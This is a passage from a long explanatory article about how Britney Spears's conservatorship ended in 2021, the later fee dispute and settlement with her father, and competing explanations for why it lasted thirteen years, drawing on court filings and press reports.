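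Her reaction is a good reason not to assume that all publicity helps. Viewers did not need to see her at her worst to understand that her father controlled her money or that she could not choose a lawyer. But a film about probate procedure alone would probably have attracted far fewer viewers.

### What the campaign changed

The court investigator, Spears's lawyer and the judge mostly reported to one another in confidence, so outsiders could not see that her repeated requests were failing. The campaigners knew far less than any of the three, but they could speak publicly, and their income did not depend on the estate or the judge.

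An outsider could also try petitioning to end the conservatorship. Stan Wantuch, who had no clear connection to Spears, did so in June 2021, and Ingham said he knew nothing about it. A stranger would have struggled to win such a case because the best evidence that Spears wanted to leave was in the sealed file.

The campaign's clearest effect was on the press. Columbia Journalism Review noted that many people had once mocked the hashtag as a conspiratorial obsession. According to The New Yorker's *The Political Scene*, journalists and filmmakers began investigating the conservatorship as campaigners publicised restrictions such as Spears's inability to choose her own lawyer. Liz Day and Samantha Stark, who made *Framing Britney Spears*, later worked with Joe Coscarelli on the June 2021 article that revealed her 2014 and 2016 requests. The article also depended on someone giving *The New York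 Times* confidential records, which the campaign can't take credit for.

Politicians noticed too, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed Spears's earnings in its analysis of a 2021 reform bill. It had also become harder for the people running the conservatorship to leave things as they were. Before 2019, few people outside the case would have noticed if the court ignored one of her requests. By the summer of 2020, protesters were outside her hearings, and her lawyer was using the scrutiny as an argument in court.

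The campaign may also have encouraged Spears. In a 2022 recording, she said she was confused that "these people are on the street fighting for me" while her mother and sister, in her view, did nothing, according to International Business Times UK's *What did Britney Spears' now-deleted tell-all statement about her conservatorship say?*. The recording shows that she knew about the protests and that they mattered to her, but not that she would have stayed silent without them. Fans who believe they got her out of the facility in 2019 have even less evidence, since early reports had described a stay of about 30 days.

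It is also hard to tell whether public pressure influenced Penny. She refused to suspend Jamie Spears in November 2020, when the campaign was already large. She suspended him in September 2021, calling the situation "untenable", and the remarks Fortune quoted do not mention the protests. A judge would be unlikely to admit that protests had swayed her. But by then she had also heard Spears speak in open court, Spears had a lawyer of her own choosing, and Jamie Spears had himself asked for the conservatorship to end.

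## 2021: how the conservatorship ended and the fee dispute that followed

On 23 June 2021, Spears told Judge Brenda Penny that she wanted her conservatorship to end. She had asked for this in private in 2014 and 2016 but had never spoken about the case in open court, as Dalton reported in *Britney Spears asks judge to free her from conservatorship* (2021). She joined the hearing by phone and read from notes for about 20 minutes, so fast that Penny twice asked her to slow down for the court reporter.

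### The statement of 23 June

In the court statement transcribed in Mossburg's *Read the full transcript of Britney Spears’ court hearing statement*, Spears first described a 2018 tour. She said her management had warned that they could sue her if she refused to do it, and that someone handed her a paper to sign as she came off stage in Las Vegas. She said she could not hire her own lawyer, so she did the tour out of fear.

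She then described the facility she had entered in early 2019. She said that it cost her $60,000 a month, that staff took away her phone, passport and credit cards, and that she could not see her children or boyfriend unless she attended sessions for ten hours a day. She said her father had approved all of it and enjoyed the control.

Her other complaints were about her life in June 2021. She had to see a therapist twice a week at an office where photographers waited for her, and people had told her she could not go on holiday to Maui unless she attended the sessions. She could not ride in her boyfriend's car or see friends who lived eight minutes away. She said she wanted another baby, but her "so-called team" would not let her see a doctor to remove a contraceptive device.

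Jamie Spears has maintained that he acted only in his daughter's best interests, as KTVU noted in *Britney Spears asks for end to conservatorship in new court filing*. He had also given up control of her personal life in September 2019, so he was not formally in charge of the rules she was living under in 2021.

Spears also said people had told her she could not marry while under the conservatorship, and in 2021 she still believed it. The claim was legally incorrect, and Ingham and the previous judge had known that in 2014.

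Spears asked Penny to let her choose her own lawyer and to end the conservatorship "without being evaluated". She didn't want another evaluation because of what had happened after an earlier one. A woman had come to her house for four hours a day over the Christmas holidays to test her, and the day after the testing finished, Spears's father phoned to tell her she had failed and would be going to the facility.

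The Probate Code's chapter on termination doesn't mention a medical evaluation. But anyone who opposed a petition could have argued that Judge Penny needed current medical evidence before releasing Spears, and Penny might well have agreed. Spears was therefore likely to end the conservatorship without an evaluation only if nobody opposed the petition, and she expected one of her relatives to oppose it.

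The statement put her objection on the public record, but it did not change her legal position because the Code required a written petition and she had made her request aloud. The 40-page official transcript became part of the public file on 7 July, as Baer reported in *Here's The Official Transcript Of Britney Spears' Explosive Conservatorship Hearing*.

### Bessemer Trust and Ingham leave

Bessemer Trust, the wealth management firm that was going to run the estate alongside Jamie Spears, withdrew days after the hearing, which left him as the sole conservator of the estate. Ingham had spent much of 2020 trying to reduce Jamie Spears's control of the money, but one of the first effects of Britney Spears's speech was to leave her father with more formal power than he would otherwise have had.

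Ingham filed his resignation on 6 July, to take effect when the court appointed a new lawyer. Spears then apparently texted Jodi Montgomery, the conservator of her person, "I'm asking u for ur assistance in getting a new attorney". Montgomery asked the court to appoint a guardian to help Spears look for a lawyer.

One of the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) two filings on 12 July was a brief with other disability and civil rights groups, *Brief of Proposed Amici Curiae Disability Rights Organizations* (Brennan-Krohn, Mizner and colleagues, 2021). It cited *Michelle K. v. Superior Court*, an appeal ruling that a conservator may not choose the conservatee's lawyer. Brennan-Krohn and colleagues added that the right to choose would be "illusory" unless Spears could use the internet and talk to lawyers in private.

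In the other filing, *Petition by ACLU for Confidential Communication and to Offer Supported Decision-Making Services* (Brennan-Krohn, Mizner and colleagues, 2021), the ACLU offered to help Spears choose a lawyer. Under supported decision-making, a person keeps the legal right to decide and picks others to help her understand the options. The help would be free and given only if Spears wanted it. The ACLU's lawyers admitted they did not know whether she did. They had seen press reports that she might already have found a commercial litigator.

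### The order of 14 July

As reported, Spears wanted Mathew Rosengart as her lawyer. He was a former federal prosecutor who worked at the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 14 July she spoke to Penny again by phone, and Penny approved her choice.

In 2008, Commissioner Reva Goetz found that Spears lacked the capacity to hire a lawyer, and the court repeated that finding in 2009. Penny could let Spears hire one in 2021 without deciding that either ruling had been a mistake, because a finding of incapacity describes a person at a particular time and Goetz's evidence was thirteen years old.

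Penny also had little legal reason to choose Spears's new lawyer herself. The Probate Code reserves court appointments for conservatees who can't or won't hire a lawyer, and Spears had just told the court that she wanted to hire one. Her existing lawyer was leaving, so Penny couldn't reject the new one on the ground that Spears already had a lawyer, as the federal judge had done in 2008.

The court was also less suspicious of Rosengart than it had been of earlier lawyers. Goetz did not know who had sent Adam Streisand, and Sam Lutfi had helped arrange the 2009 attempt to hire a lawyer. Rosengart came openly from a large firm, and Spears had asked for him herself, after the judge had heard from her directly.

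The Legislature's new rules on choosing a lawyer had not yet taken effect, so none of this depended on a change in the law. Penny's order therefore suggests that a court could have reconsidered the old finding years earlier, though nobody seems to have asked a court to do so between 2009 and 2021.

Rosengart soon used the order to argue that if Spears had "sufficient capacity to choose her own legal counsel", she also had enough to nominate a new conservator, according to Stereogum's *Britney Spears Files To Remove Father From Conservatorship*. The argument is a good one, because choosing an accountant as conservator is not much harder than choosing a lawyer. It doesn't show that she could manage $60 million alone, but Rosengart was not yet asking Penny to decide that.

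### Why Rosengart went after the father first

On 26 July, Rosengart petitioned to remove Jamie Spears as conservator of the estate and replace him with Jason Rubin, a certified public accountant. He did not yet ask Penny to end the conservatorship. According to Court TV, he wrote that he was first dealing with "the most pressing issue facing Ms. Spears".

In the 120-page petition, Rosengart relied only on section 2650(j) of the Probate Code, which lets a judge remove a conservator when this is in the conservatee's best interests. Reporters concentrated on the accusations, and Hot Press quoted his line that "serious questions abound" about Jamie Spears's "potential misconduct", but Rosengart did not ask Penny to rule on them. In *Supplemental Petition for Suspension and Removal* (Rosengart, Rowen and colleagues, 2021), filed on 30 August, Britney Spears's lawyers repeated that the issues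 of misconduct were "not, at this time on this Petition, before the Court".

This made the case much easier to win. Rosengart only had to prove that Britney would be better off without her father as conservator, not that Jamie Spears had taken too much money or treated her badly. Montgomery swore that she and the medical team agreed he should stop serving as conservator, and recommended that no family member take the role. Lynne Spears, Britney's mother, declared that he could not put their daughter's interests ahead of his own. Britney was also refusing to work while he stayed, so the estate was losing income.

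Her lawyers gave further reasons in *Ex Parte Application for an Order to Advance September 29 Hearing Date* (Rosengart, Rowen and colleagues, 2021), filed on 5 August. They said that the estate had lost some of Spears's money through overpayment and waste, and that a full investigation could begin only once her father was no longer conservator. If Penny suspended him, he would have to hand over the estate to a successor who could examine its records, whereas he would have stayed in charge until the last day if the conservatorship had simply ended.

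Suspension was also quicker, because Penny could suspend a conservator before a full hearing if the delay might harm the conservatee or her estate. To end the conservatorship, she would have had to find that Spears no longer needed one, which could have led to the evaluation Spears was trying to avoid.

Under this approach, Spears did not formally ask for the conservatorship to end until 22 September, ten weeks after she got her own lawyer. Rosengart could have filed both petitions in July, but the delay was probably reasonable. Her father was still defending the conservatorship in July, and a contested petition to end it might have taken much longer.

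The court had scheduled the removal hearing for mid-December, then moved it to 29 September. In the August application, Rosengart and colleagues asked for a date as early as 23 August or, failing that, an immediate suspension. Rosengart said under oath that Spears had wanted a short holiday in Maui in late July, that her father or his representative had opposed it as unnecessary, and that the firm had to intervene to get it approved. Penny refused an emergency hearing, saying the matter could wait until September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britney Spears’ father files to end 13-year conservatorship* (2021).

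### Jamie Spears changes his position

Jamie Spears replied on 12 August. He said his daughter had been in crisis when the conservatorship began, defended his record and attacked Lynne's declaration, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. He saw no urgent reason to leave, but he conceded that a public battle over his role would not be good for Britney and said he would cooperate in an orderly transition to a new conservator.

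Jamie Spears wanted the court to deal with some matters before he left, including his latest accounts. Conservators normally have good reason to want their accounts approved, because approval makes it harder to sue them later over the same spending. But these accounts included bills that Spears was disputing, among them Holland & Knight's charges for media work and the $500,000 for Tri Star, her former business manager. Rosengart and colleagues valued the payments at about $2 million and called the proposal an attempt to extort her. Jamie Spears's lawyers said they had already been negotiating with Ingham, and her lawyers replied that those talks had failed.

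Rosengart was also demanding documents and sworn testimony from Jamie Spears. On 7 September, Jamie asked Penny to end the conservatorship. His lawyers wrote that recent events had "called into question" whether the grounds for it still existed, according to Complete Music Update. If his daughter wanted it to end and believed she could handle her own life, he thought she should get the chance.

His lawyers said he did this because he was listening to his daughter, which may be true, but the timing suggests it was not his only reason. Britney had asked for her freedom eleven weeks earlier, and the conservatorship's lawyers had known what she wanted since 2014. His August response contained no warning that he would change his position, and there is no sign that her health changed in the 26 days between the two filings.

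Rosengart suspected that Jamie Spears wanted to avoid answering questions under oath. KTVU called his request to end the conservatorship "a major reversal and possibly strategic move". If Penny had granted it immediately, Jamie Spears would have avoided a suspension, and his opponents might have lost some of their means of obtaining the records. He kept fighting over testimony afterwards, which fits Rosengart's suspicion, but he might have done so on his lawyers' advice if he feared a lawsuit, whatever his motives for the request.

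Whatever he intended, Jamie Spears, the person most likely to oppose ending the conservatorship, had now asked the court to end it. Rosengart called the filing "another legal victory for Britney Spears — a massive one", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Mr. Spears has heard his daughter’* (2021), but kept pressing for his suspension as conservator.

On 22 September, Britney Spears' attorney asked Penny to remove Jamie Spears by the 29th and end the conservatorship that autumn, as *Britney Spears' attorney proposes that her conservatorship end this fall* (2021) reported. Montgomery also consented to ending it, though she would have lost her position.

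### The suspension and the end

On 29 September, Penny suspended Jamie Spears, as Dalton reported in *Judge suspends Britney Spears' father from conservatorship* (2021). She put John Zabel, an accountant from outside the family, in charge of the estate in his place. Britney Spears remained a conservatee for another 44 days.

| From | Spears's lawyer | In control of her estate | In control of her personal life |
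|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Samuel Ingham | Jamie Spears, with Bessemer Trust due to join him | Jodi Montgomery |
| Early July | Ingham, who had resigned but not yet left | Jamie Spears alone | Jodi Montgomery |
| 14 July | Mathew Rosengart | Jamie Spears alone | Jodi Montgomery |
| 29 September | Mathew Rosengart | John Zabel | Jodi Montgomery |
| 12 November | Mathew Rosengart | Britney Spears | Britney Spears |

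Penny ended the conservatorship on 12 November 2021, with immediate effect. She found that it was "no longer required", which is the test in the Probate Code. Nobody objected, and she did not order a new evaluation. Zabel kept limited powers to complete the transfer of Spears's assets and settle her remaining financial affairs.

The conservatorship ended after thirteen years and nine months, less than four months after Spears got a lawyer of her own choosing. She never had the contested hearing that Ingham may have feared, or the jury trial she could have demanded.

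Penny's finding applied only to November 2021. She did not rule that the conservatorship had been wrong in 2008, or say when Spears had stopped needing it. Jamie Spears could therefore keep saying that it had worked, and his daughter that it had been abusive, without contradicting the order. Because Penny had only suspended him before the conservatorship ended, she never had to decide whether to remove him permanently.

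### The fight over fees

On 15 December 2021, after the conservatorship had ended, Jamie Spears asked the court to make his daughter's estate pay his new lawyers. He said this would help wind up the case quickly, and argued that nobody would agree to be a conservator if a conservatee could leave them with ruinous legal costs over "unfounded allegations", according to Complete Music Update.

This argument is serious because relatives take on conservatorships under a judge's supervision, and some conservatees will make false accusations against them. But the estate does not have to pay for everything a conservator's lawyers do. Rosengart and colleagues had already cited the *Lefkowitz* ruling, in which an appeal court refused to charge an estate for a conservator's defence of his own character and reputation. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the lawyers had been working for Britney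 Spears or protecting her father.

Jamie Spears's former lawyers were also seeking payment from Britney, in a request pending since March 2021. Lynne Spears asked for $663,000 towards the fees of lawyers she had hired in 2019 to help her daughter gain independence, according to CBS News' *Britney Spears files objection to paying $663,000 of her mother's legal fees*. Lynne's lawyers said Britney had "enthusiastically agreed" to the help. Rosengart replied that Lynne had filed the request in bad faith.

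In more detailed allegations in January 2022, Rosengart said that Jamie Spears had paid himself more than $6 million, used his position to promote his career as a chef, and isolated his daughter by removing people who disagreed with him. Rosengart also wanted to know whether Jamie Spears had read Britney's messages to her therapist and to Ingham.

Rosengart supported these claims with a 27-page declaration by Sherine Ebadi, a former FBI agent who worked for the investigations firm Kroll. According to BuzzFeed News' *Britney Spears’ Attorney Revealed New Details*, she corroborated the surveillance allegations that a security firm employee had made the previous September. Her declaration is stronger evidence than a lawyer's summary because she made it under oath after examining documents. But she was working for Spears's side, and Jamie Spears's lawyers never got to question her at a trial.

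The two sides then fought over who should testify. Jamie Spears wanted to question his daughter under oath about her objections to his accounts, her social media posts and the book she was writing. Her lawyers responded in June 2022 with *Britney Jean Spears's Opposition to James P. Spears's Motion to Compel Deposition* (Rosengart, Bertzyk and colleagues, 2022). They pointed out that a conservator has to justify his own spending, and that she could know little about accounts he had kept from her. They also said he had avoided his own deposition for eight months and would sit for it only if she sat for hers.

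Jamie Spears had a fair reason to question his daughter about her public accusations of abuse against him. Those accusations were a much weaker reason to question her about his accounts, which were what the court had to approve. That July, Judge Penny ruled that Britney Spears did not have to testify.

### The settlement

Spears and her father settled on 25 April 2024, shortly before a hearing on the remaining issues. A judge approved the agreement the next day, according to NBC Miami's *Britney and Jamie Spears settle legal dispute over conservatorship*. Neither side disclosed the terms. One filing stated that Jamie Spears "is fully and finally discharged as Former Conservator of the Estate", as TheWrap reported in *Britney Spears and Father Settle Legal Fees*.

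The terms seem to have come out in 2025, when *People* magazine obtained court documents. According to Eastern Mirror's summary of the magazine's report, Spears agreed to pay $500,000, plus $1.62 million to her father's lawyers. She paid in full within 60 days, according to The News' *Britney Spears paid millions to break free from dad Jamie's conservatorship*. Both accounts are second-hand, so the exact division of the money may be wrong.

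Britney Spears's father, Jamie, had asked for more than $2 million in legal fees, and Rosengart had objected to her paying any of them. If the figures are right, she paid about $2.12 million, roughly the amount her father wanted.

But continuing the dispute would also have cost Spears money and prolonged her court fight with her father over the years she most wanted to leave behind. The payment was about 3.5 per cent of an estate worth $60 million when the conservatorship ended. Rosengart said her freedom now included not having to be "entangled with legal proceedings", according to *Britney Spears, father settle dispute over legal fees*.

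Because of the settlement, no court decided whether Jamie Spears had overpaid himself or Tri Star, spied on his daughter's conversations with her lawyer, or forced her into the facility in 2019. The settlement also left undecided what part Tri Star had played in setting up the conservatorship. According to the Los Angeles Times, Rosengart had filed emails in July 2022 that he said contradicted the firm's denials, among them sworn testimony by its employee Robin Greenhill. Tri Star and Jamie Spears deny wrongdoing.

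Spears had told Penny in June 2021 that her father and the others responsible "should be in jail". A year later, Rosengart and colleagues wrote that her father's new lawyers wanted her to fund his defence against possible civil suits or a criminal indictment, but that no action was pending against him. No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged him or anyone else over how the conservatorship was run.

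## Why it lasted thirteen years: the explanations compared

Judge Penny found in November 2021 that Spears no longer needed a conservatorship. The judge did not say why it had lasted thirteen years, and after the 2024 settlement no other judge had to decide that question. Jamie Spears and two of his daughter's former partners say it protected her. Others blame the fees, the lawyers, the judges or the secrecy. More than one of these explanations could be right, and one that fits 2008 may not fit 2018.

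### The case that it protected her

Jamie Spears defended the conservatorship in an interview with *The Mail on Sunday* in December 2022. "Where would Britney be right now without that conservatorship?" he asked, adding that he did not know if she would be alive. According to The Independent's *Britney Spears's father Jamie calls her controversial conservatorship a 'great tool'*, he also said it had helped her regain control of her finances and partial custody of her sons.

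Nobody can know what would have happened to Spears without a conservator, but in early 2008 her father had good reason to fear for her and to want authority over her at once. Doctors had held her in hospital twice in a month, and the family believed that the man living in her house was controlling her. That danger justifies an emergency order in 2008 much better than it justifies a conservatorship in 2015.

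He has some evidence for his claim about the children. Spears lost her visits with them after the first hospital hold in January 2008 and got them back that July, less than six months after he became conservator. A family court would probably find it easier to allow visits if a grandfather who answered to another judge was running the household. But she regained the visits while the order was still temporary, so their return was not in itself a reason to remove the order's end date three months later.

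Her later access to the boys reflects less well on her father. In August 2019, Spears and her ex-husband, Kevin Federline, formally cut her share of custody from 50 to 30 per cent. They had reportedly agreed to this a year earlier, but put it in writing only after the alleged altercation between her father and one of the boys. Tish Yates, her former head of wardrobe, alleged in a 2021 documentary that arguments between Spears and the people in charge of her often escalated into threats about her children. If so, the conservatorship's help with custody also gave the people running it a way to pressure her.

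Jamie Spears told *The Mail on Sunday* that Britney's sons "didn't miss time with their mother". *Britney Spears Slams Parents for 'Secretly' Taking Her Sons to Beach* (Nelson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 she accused her parents of "secretly" taking the boys to the beach without her during the conservatorship. Even if she is right about the trip, her father may still have helped her to see her sons in 2008.

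His claim about money is weaker. 6abc quotes him as saying "she was broke", but she had money in a trust that the conservators could not access at first.

Jason Trawick, her former fiancé, was co-conservator of her person until January 2013. CinemaBlend's *Britney Spears’ Ex Is Rooting For Her* reported that he wished her well but believed she had needed the conservatorship. On a podcast in January 2023, he said it had given her therapy and structure and kept away people who were bad for her. "It shouldn't have ended when I was there," he said, but he did not know when it should have ended. Trawick was defending an arrangement he had helped run, but he also knew Spears better than any judge did. His evidence covers only the period up to his departure, almost nine years before the conservatorship ended.

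In June 2021, Federline's lawyer said that Federline supported Spears's wish to end the conservatorship. In 2022, Federline told an Australian television programme that he was certain it had saved her life, and said of her father, "I feel like he saved her back then." He may have thought that she needed it in 2008 but no longer did. His 2025 memoir, however, suggested that releasing her may have been a mistake. "Something bad is going to happen if things don't change," he wrote, according to Straight Arrow News' *Memoir by Britney Spears’ ex-husband puts spotlight on conservatorship*.

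A conservatorship can help someone who does not legally need it. Nolo's *How the Britney Spears Case Might Change Conservatorship Law Forever* explains that courts appoint a conservator of the estate only for people who can't manage their finances or hire someone to do it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Britney Spears’ conservatorship shines a light on the legal remedy’s harsh reality* (2021), Leslie Salzman, a law professor who specialises in conservatorships, said she thought Spears could have hired a financial management company or relied on a trusted friend.

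Salzman and the other experts in that article had not seen the court's files. They said Spears might have an underlying condition that justified the conservatorship, but it would have to be extremely serious. A doctor interviewed by The Hospitalist said he had never seen a conservatorship "used like this for someone who is working", though he imagined there was another side to the story. While the medical evidence stays sealed, outsiders can't rule out that she met the test for some or all of those years.

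### How any outcome could confirm the need

Jamie Spears treated his daughter's career success as proof that the conservatorship was working, but, as Johnson (2021) noted, her lawyers and fans thought it proved she didn't need one.

Both interpretations are possible because a person who does well under supervision may or may not still need it. Similarly, a patient whose blood pressure is normal on medication may have recovered or may still need the medication. To find out, her doctor has to lower the dose and measure again.

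Spears's setbacks counted only against her. In 2014 her lawyer reported her anger to the judge as a problem, and in 2016 the investigator cited "intermittent" drug issues as a reason to continue. When things went well, Andrew Wallet cited her improved wellbeing in support of his pay as co-conservator. If improvement is taken as evidence that a conservatorship works, and setbacks as evidence that it is needed, then nothing about how the person is doing can become a reason to end it.

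The court could have reduced its control gradually. A judge could have let Spears run a household budget or choose her own friends for six months, then reviewed the results. Goetz took a small step like this in March 2008, when she let Spears keep her entertainment lawyer. In 2014, Goetz set conditions that Spears could at least pass or fail, a therapist and a year of clean drug tests, but she did not promise to release Spears if she passed.

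Critics of the conservatorship can also treat any outcome as support for their view. They can say Spears never needed a conservator if she does well on her own, or that the conservatorship damaged her if she does badly.

### Her life since 2021

Spears published a memoir, *The Woman in Me*, in 2023. She has sold her music catalogue for a reported $200 million, according to Extra's *Britney Spears’ Former Assistant Sounds the Alarm After Her DUI Arrest* (2026).

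On 4 March 2026, the California Highway Patrol arrested Spears on suspicion of driving under the influence of alcohol and drugs. Extra's *Britney Spears Takes Plea Deal in DUI Case* (2026) reported that she voluntarily entered a treatment facility on 12 April and left after 18 days. On 4 May she pleaded guilty to reckless driving, and her lawyer, Michael Goldstein, said prosecutors had agreed to dismiss the more serious charge. Yu's *Britney Spears pleads guilty in DUI case* (2026) reported that he said she had accepted responsibility and taken "significant steps" to change.

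People who share Federline's view can cite these events as the trouble he predicted, but a driving offence is not part of the legal test, which is about basic needs, money and undue influence. The arrest also came more than four years after Penny's order, so it is poor evidence of Spears's condition in 2021, let alone in 2012.

The conservatorship may have contributed to her later difficulties. Spears wrote in her memoir that it "made me into a child", as quoted in OK! Magazine's *Britney Spears Breaks Her Silence* (2026). In August 2026 she said it had damaged her "heart and soul", according to The News International's *Britney Spears reveals how 13-year conservatorship damaged her 'heart and soul'* (2026). Other people made most of her practical decisions from the age of 26 to 39, which could leave anyone badly prepared to live independently. But she also had serious difficulties before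 2008, and nobody can know how she would have lived without a conservator.

Five trouble-free years would not have settled the question either. She might have recovered with the conservatorship's help, or never have needed it.

The 2026 sentence is more useful as an example of a narrower measure. Spears received 12 months' probation and must see a psychologist weekly and a psychiatrist twice a month. Police can test her for alcohol and drugs. These terms resemble the conditions Goetz set in 2014, but they have an end date, and Spears keeps control of her money and her choice of lawyer.

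### The people she paid

In 2016, Elaine Renoire, who led a group that campaigned against abuse by guardians, said there was "little incentive to end" the conservatorship while Spears was earning so much and the lawyers and conservators were getting paid. Flaherty, a lawyer who represents people under conservatorship, similarly told The 19th (2021) that "whenever someone is getting paid, look at what people are incentivized to do."

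Most of Flaherty's clients have far less money than Spears, which is a problem for this explanation. She said that court-appointed conservators often receive a flat fee for each case and so take on many of them. A conservator with too many cases may never ask whether a particular client still needs one, so a conservatorship can outlast its purpose through neglect, even when nobody is making much money from it.

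Spears stopped performing in January 2019, which ended new touring income and the commissions on it. Wallet resigned that March, and Spears's business manager left in 2020. If commissions had been the main reason the conservatorship continued, it should have become much easier to end in 2019, but it lasted nearly three more years. Her father's salary and the lawyers' fees did continue, though, and he may have expected her to return to work.

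In March 2018, when the conservatorship was still paying Jamie Spears well, unnamed sources said he was considering ending it after that year's tour. By October, Britney Spears had announced a second residency, and the conservatorship continued. The reports may have been wrong, or he may have changed his mind once there was more work to manage.

Money probably explains why people stayed silent better than it explains any deliberate plan to keep Spears in the conservatorship. A conservator who honestly believed he was helping would still have had little reason to look for evidence that he wasn't, and nearly all the people who knew the case best had as little reason to look.

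### A lawyer, a familiar courtroom and fear

Spears had no lawyer of her own choosing until July 2021, and her court-appointed lawyer did not petition to end the conservatorship. His approach was not unusual. In *Right to Counsel in Restoration of Rights Cases*, Pollock and Rusciano note that in some states, the lawyer appointed for someone trying to regain her rights may argue only for her best interests. The federal Administration for Community Living says lawyers may also be reluctant to take on clients who want to end a guardianship.

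Barbara Jagiello, who has litigated probate cases in San Francisco for more than 40 years, told the Los Angeles Times that "it's harder to undo something than to do something". She described the probate court as a cosy place where judges, investigators, lawyers and professional conservators know one another and the conservatee is the outsider. She said that a judge who appoints a conservator has already decided that the conservator is a more reliable source of information than the conservatee, and that the conservator is usually well dressed and well spoken.

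Jagiello's account helps explain why an investigator who had also spoken to the conservators and Spears's doctors gave her complaints so little weight. It fits Jamie Spears less well, since he was a relative with no professional standing in probate, but his lawyers were regulars of the kind Jagiello describes.

Andy Mayoras, another probate lawyer, pointed to fear. A conservatee who complains has to consider what will happen if she loses and goes home to the people she complained about. He said that if she is too frightened to speak, the conservatorship will "continue year after year after year". Spears did speak up in 2014, 2016 and 2019, so fear can't be the whole explanation, but it could explain the long gaps between her requests.

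According to Brooklyn Law School, uncertainty about the standard of proof made a conservatorship harder to end, because a conservatee and her lawyer could not be sure what they had to prove.

### What a judge risks

The ACLU's *How Conservatorship Threatens Britney Spears’ Civil Rights* describes judges as "very reluctant to lift conservatorships" but does not explain why. One likely reason is that a judge who wrongly ends a conservatorship faces far more blame than one who wrongly continues it.

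If Goetz had released Spears in 2014 and someone had then taken her money, reporters would have found the order and asked why Goetz signed it. If Goetz instead continued a conservatorship that Spears no longer needed, reporters would have no obvious disaster to cover. Spears would be harmed, but most of the evidence would be in a sealed file, and nobody could prove how well she would have managed alone.

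A conscientious judge could keep extending a conservatorship without thinking of her own reputation. Ending it might lead to permanent harm, whereas she can correct an unneeded extension at the next review. This is a sensible reason for caution at any one review, but it is just as persuasive at every later one.

This explanation fits the case well, but no direct evidence supports it. Neither Goetz nor Penny is known to have said she feared blame. In the 2014 transcript, Goetz seems more annoyed by Spears's accusations against her father than worried about the consequences of releasing her.

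By the autumn of 2021, the risks for a judge had changed. The public had heard Spears describe her life, so Judge Penny could expect heavy criticism if she continued the conservatorship. Both conservators in office that summer had also agreed to end it, so Penny would not be solely responsible if the release went badly.

### How little it takes to last thirteen years

An unneeded conservatorship can last for many years, even if nobody is acting in bad faith, when each review is unlikely to end it. Suppose a court reviews it once a year and each review has a 5 per cent chance of ending it. It will last another 20 years on average (1 ÷ 0.05), and its chance of lasting through 13 reviews is about 51 per cent (0.95¹³). If each review has a 20 per cent chance of ending it, the average falls to 5 years and the chance of lasting through 13 reviews falls to about 5.5 per cent.

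The 5 and 20 per cent figures are illustrations, not estimates of how California courts behave. One review a year is also a high figure to assume. The Los Angeles Times gave the interval as 18 months, and for most of the case the Code required a review only after the first year and every two years after that. On that schedule, a court would hold seven reviews in 13 years.

| Chance that a review ends it | Average duration, yearly reviews | Still in place after 13 years | Average duration, review after one year and then every two | Still in place after 13 years |
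|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 20 years | 51 per cent | 39 years | 70 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 5 years | 5.5 per cent | 9 years | 21 per cent |

The calculation also assumes that the result of one review does not affect the next. But an investigator can read the last report and will often speak to the same conservator and doctors. If every review repeated the result of the first, a conservatorship with a 5 per cent chance of ending at the first review would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting through all 13. A critical report could also make release more likely at the next review, but Spears's conservatorship continued for years after the investigator called for "a pathway to independence" in 2016.

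In March 2021, Jamie Spears's lawyer Vivian Thoreen defended the conservatorship by saying that court investigators had allowed it to continue. The same figures help to assess that argument. Suppose that reviews never end a conservatorship that someone needs. If each review has only a 5 per cent chance of ending an unneeded one, a needed conservatorship is about twice as likely as an unneeded one to survive 13 reviews, so survival is weak evidence of need. If the chance is 20 per cent, a needed conservatorship is about 18 times as likely to survive, and Thoreen's argument would be strong.

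Her argument therefore depends on how thorough the reviews were. In 2016, Spears told the investigator that she wanted to leave the conservatorship, and no petition followed. This suggests that the lower figure is closer, at least for that review.

### What changed in 2021

If the conservatorship lasted because Spears needed it, her condition should have changed before it ended, but no such change is publicly known. The court had made the order permanent because of undue influence and her complex business affairs, and when it ended in November 2021 she was still famous and worth about $60 million. The legal test had not changed either, and Penny had been the judge since at least 2019.

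Spears may have recovered gradually. In July 2021 her mother's lawyer said that her capacity was "certainly different today than it was in 2008". But if she had recovered, nobody has explained why the court found out in 2021 rather than in 2016 or 2019. Penny ended the conservatorship without a new evaluation or any opposition, so the judge never had to test the evidence that Spears still needed it. The ending is therefore better evidence about what kept the conservatorship in place than about Spears's health.

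Several other conditions did change. Closed hearings and sealed papers had kept outsiders from learning that Spears wanted to leave, but by the end of June 2021 the public knew. She then got her own lawyer, who demanded documents and testimony from her father, and her father asked the court to end the conservatorship.

| Date | What Spears's side asked for | Lawyer of her choosing | Public knew she wanted to leave | Conservator agreed | Result |
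|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An end, informally through Ingham | No | No | No sign of it | Goetz set conditions |
| 2016 | An end, in an interview with the investigator | No | No | No sign of it | Investigator recommended continuing |
| November 2020 | Her father's suspension | No, but Ingham was now fighting him | Only in part | No | Penny refused |
| November 2021 | An end, in open court and in writing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Penny ended it |

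The events of 2020 suggest that publicity was not enough to end the conservatorship, since the campaign was already large when Penny refused to suspend Jamie Spears. But Ingham had not asked her to end it, so nobody knows how she would have responded to a petition to do so that year.

Between 2020 and 2021, the request, the lawyer, the publicity and the conservator's position all changed. With only one case, there is no way to tell how much each change mattered.

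The changes probably also depended on one another. Public attention may have made it harder for Penny to refuse Spears a lawyer. The lawyer's demands for evidence may have persuaded her father to give up, and once he had, nobody was left to insist on an evaluation. If so, Spears might have stayed in the conservatorship longer without any one of these changes, and its end had no single cause. Measuring how much a lawyer matters alone would require studying conservatees who got a lawyer but no public attention.

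## Other people under guardianship: how often they get out and what reforms have changed

Very few people under guardianship get any public attention, and most differ from Spears in other ways too. She was 26 when a court put her father in charge of her affairs, and she spent most of the next ten years recording and touring. Guardianship usually lasts for the rest of a person's life, according to *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018), a brief by two staff members of the American Bar Association's Commission on Law and Aging. It usually ends because the person has died, according to the accompanying webinar slides (Wood, Pogach and colleagues, 2018).

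Spears also had a lawyer throughout her conservatorship, though he did little to end it. In 2018, only twelve states guaranteed a court-appointed lawyer to someone trying to end a guardianship. Wood and Pogach wrote that people in other states rarely had the money to hire one.

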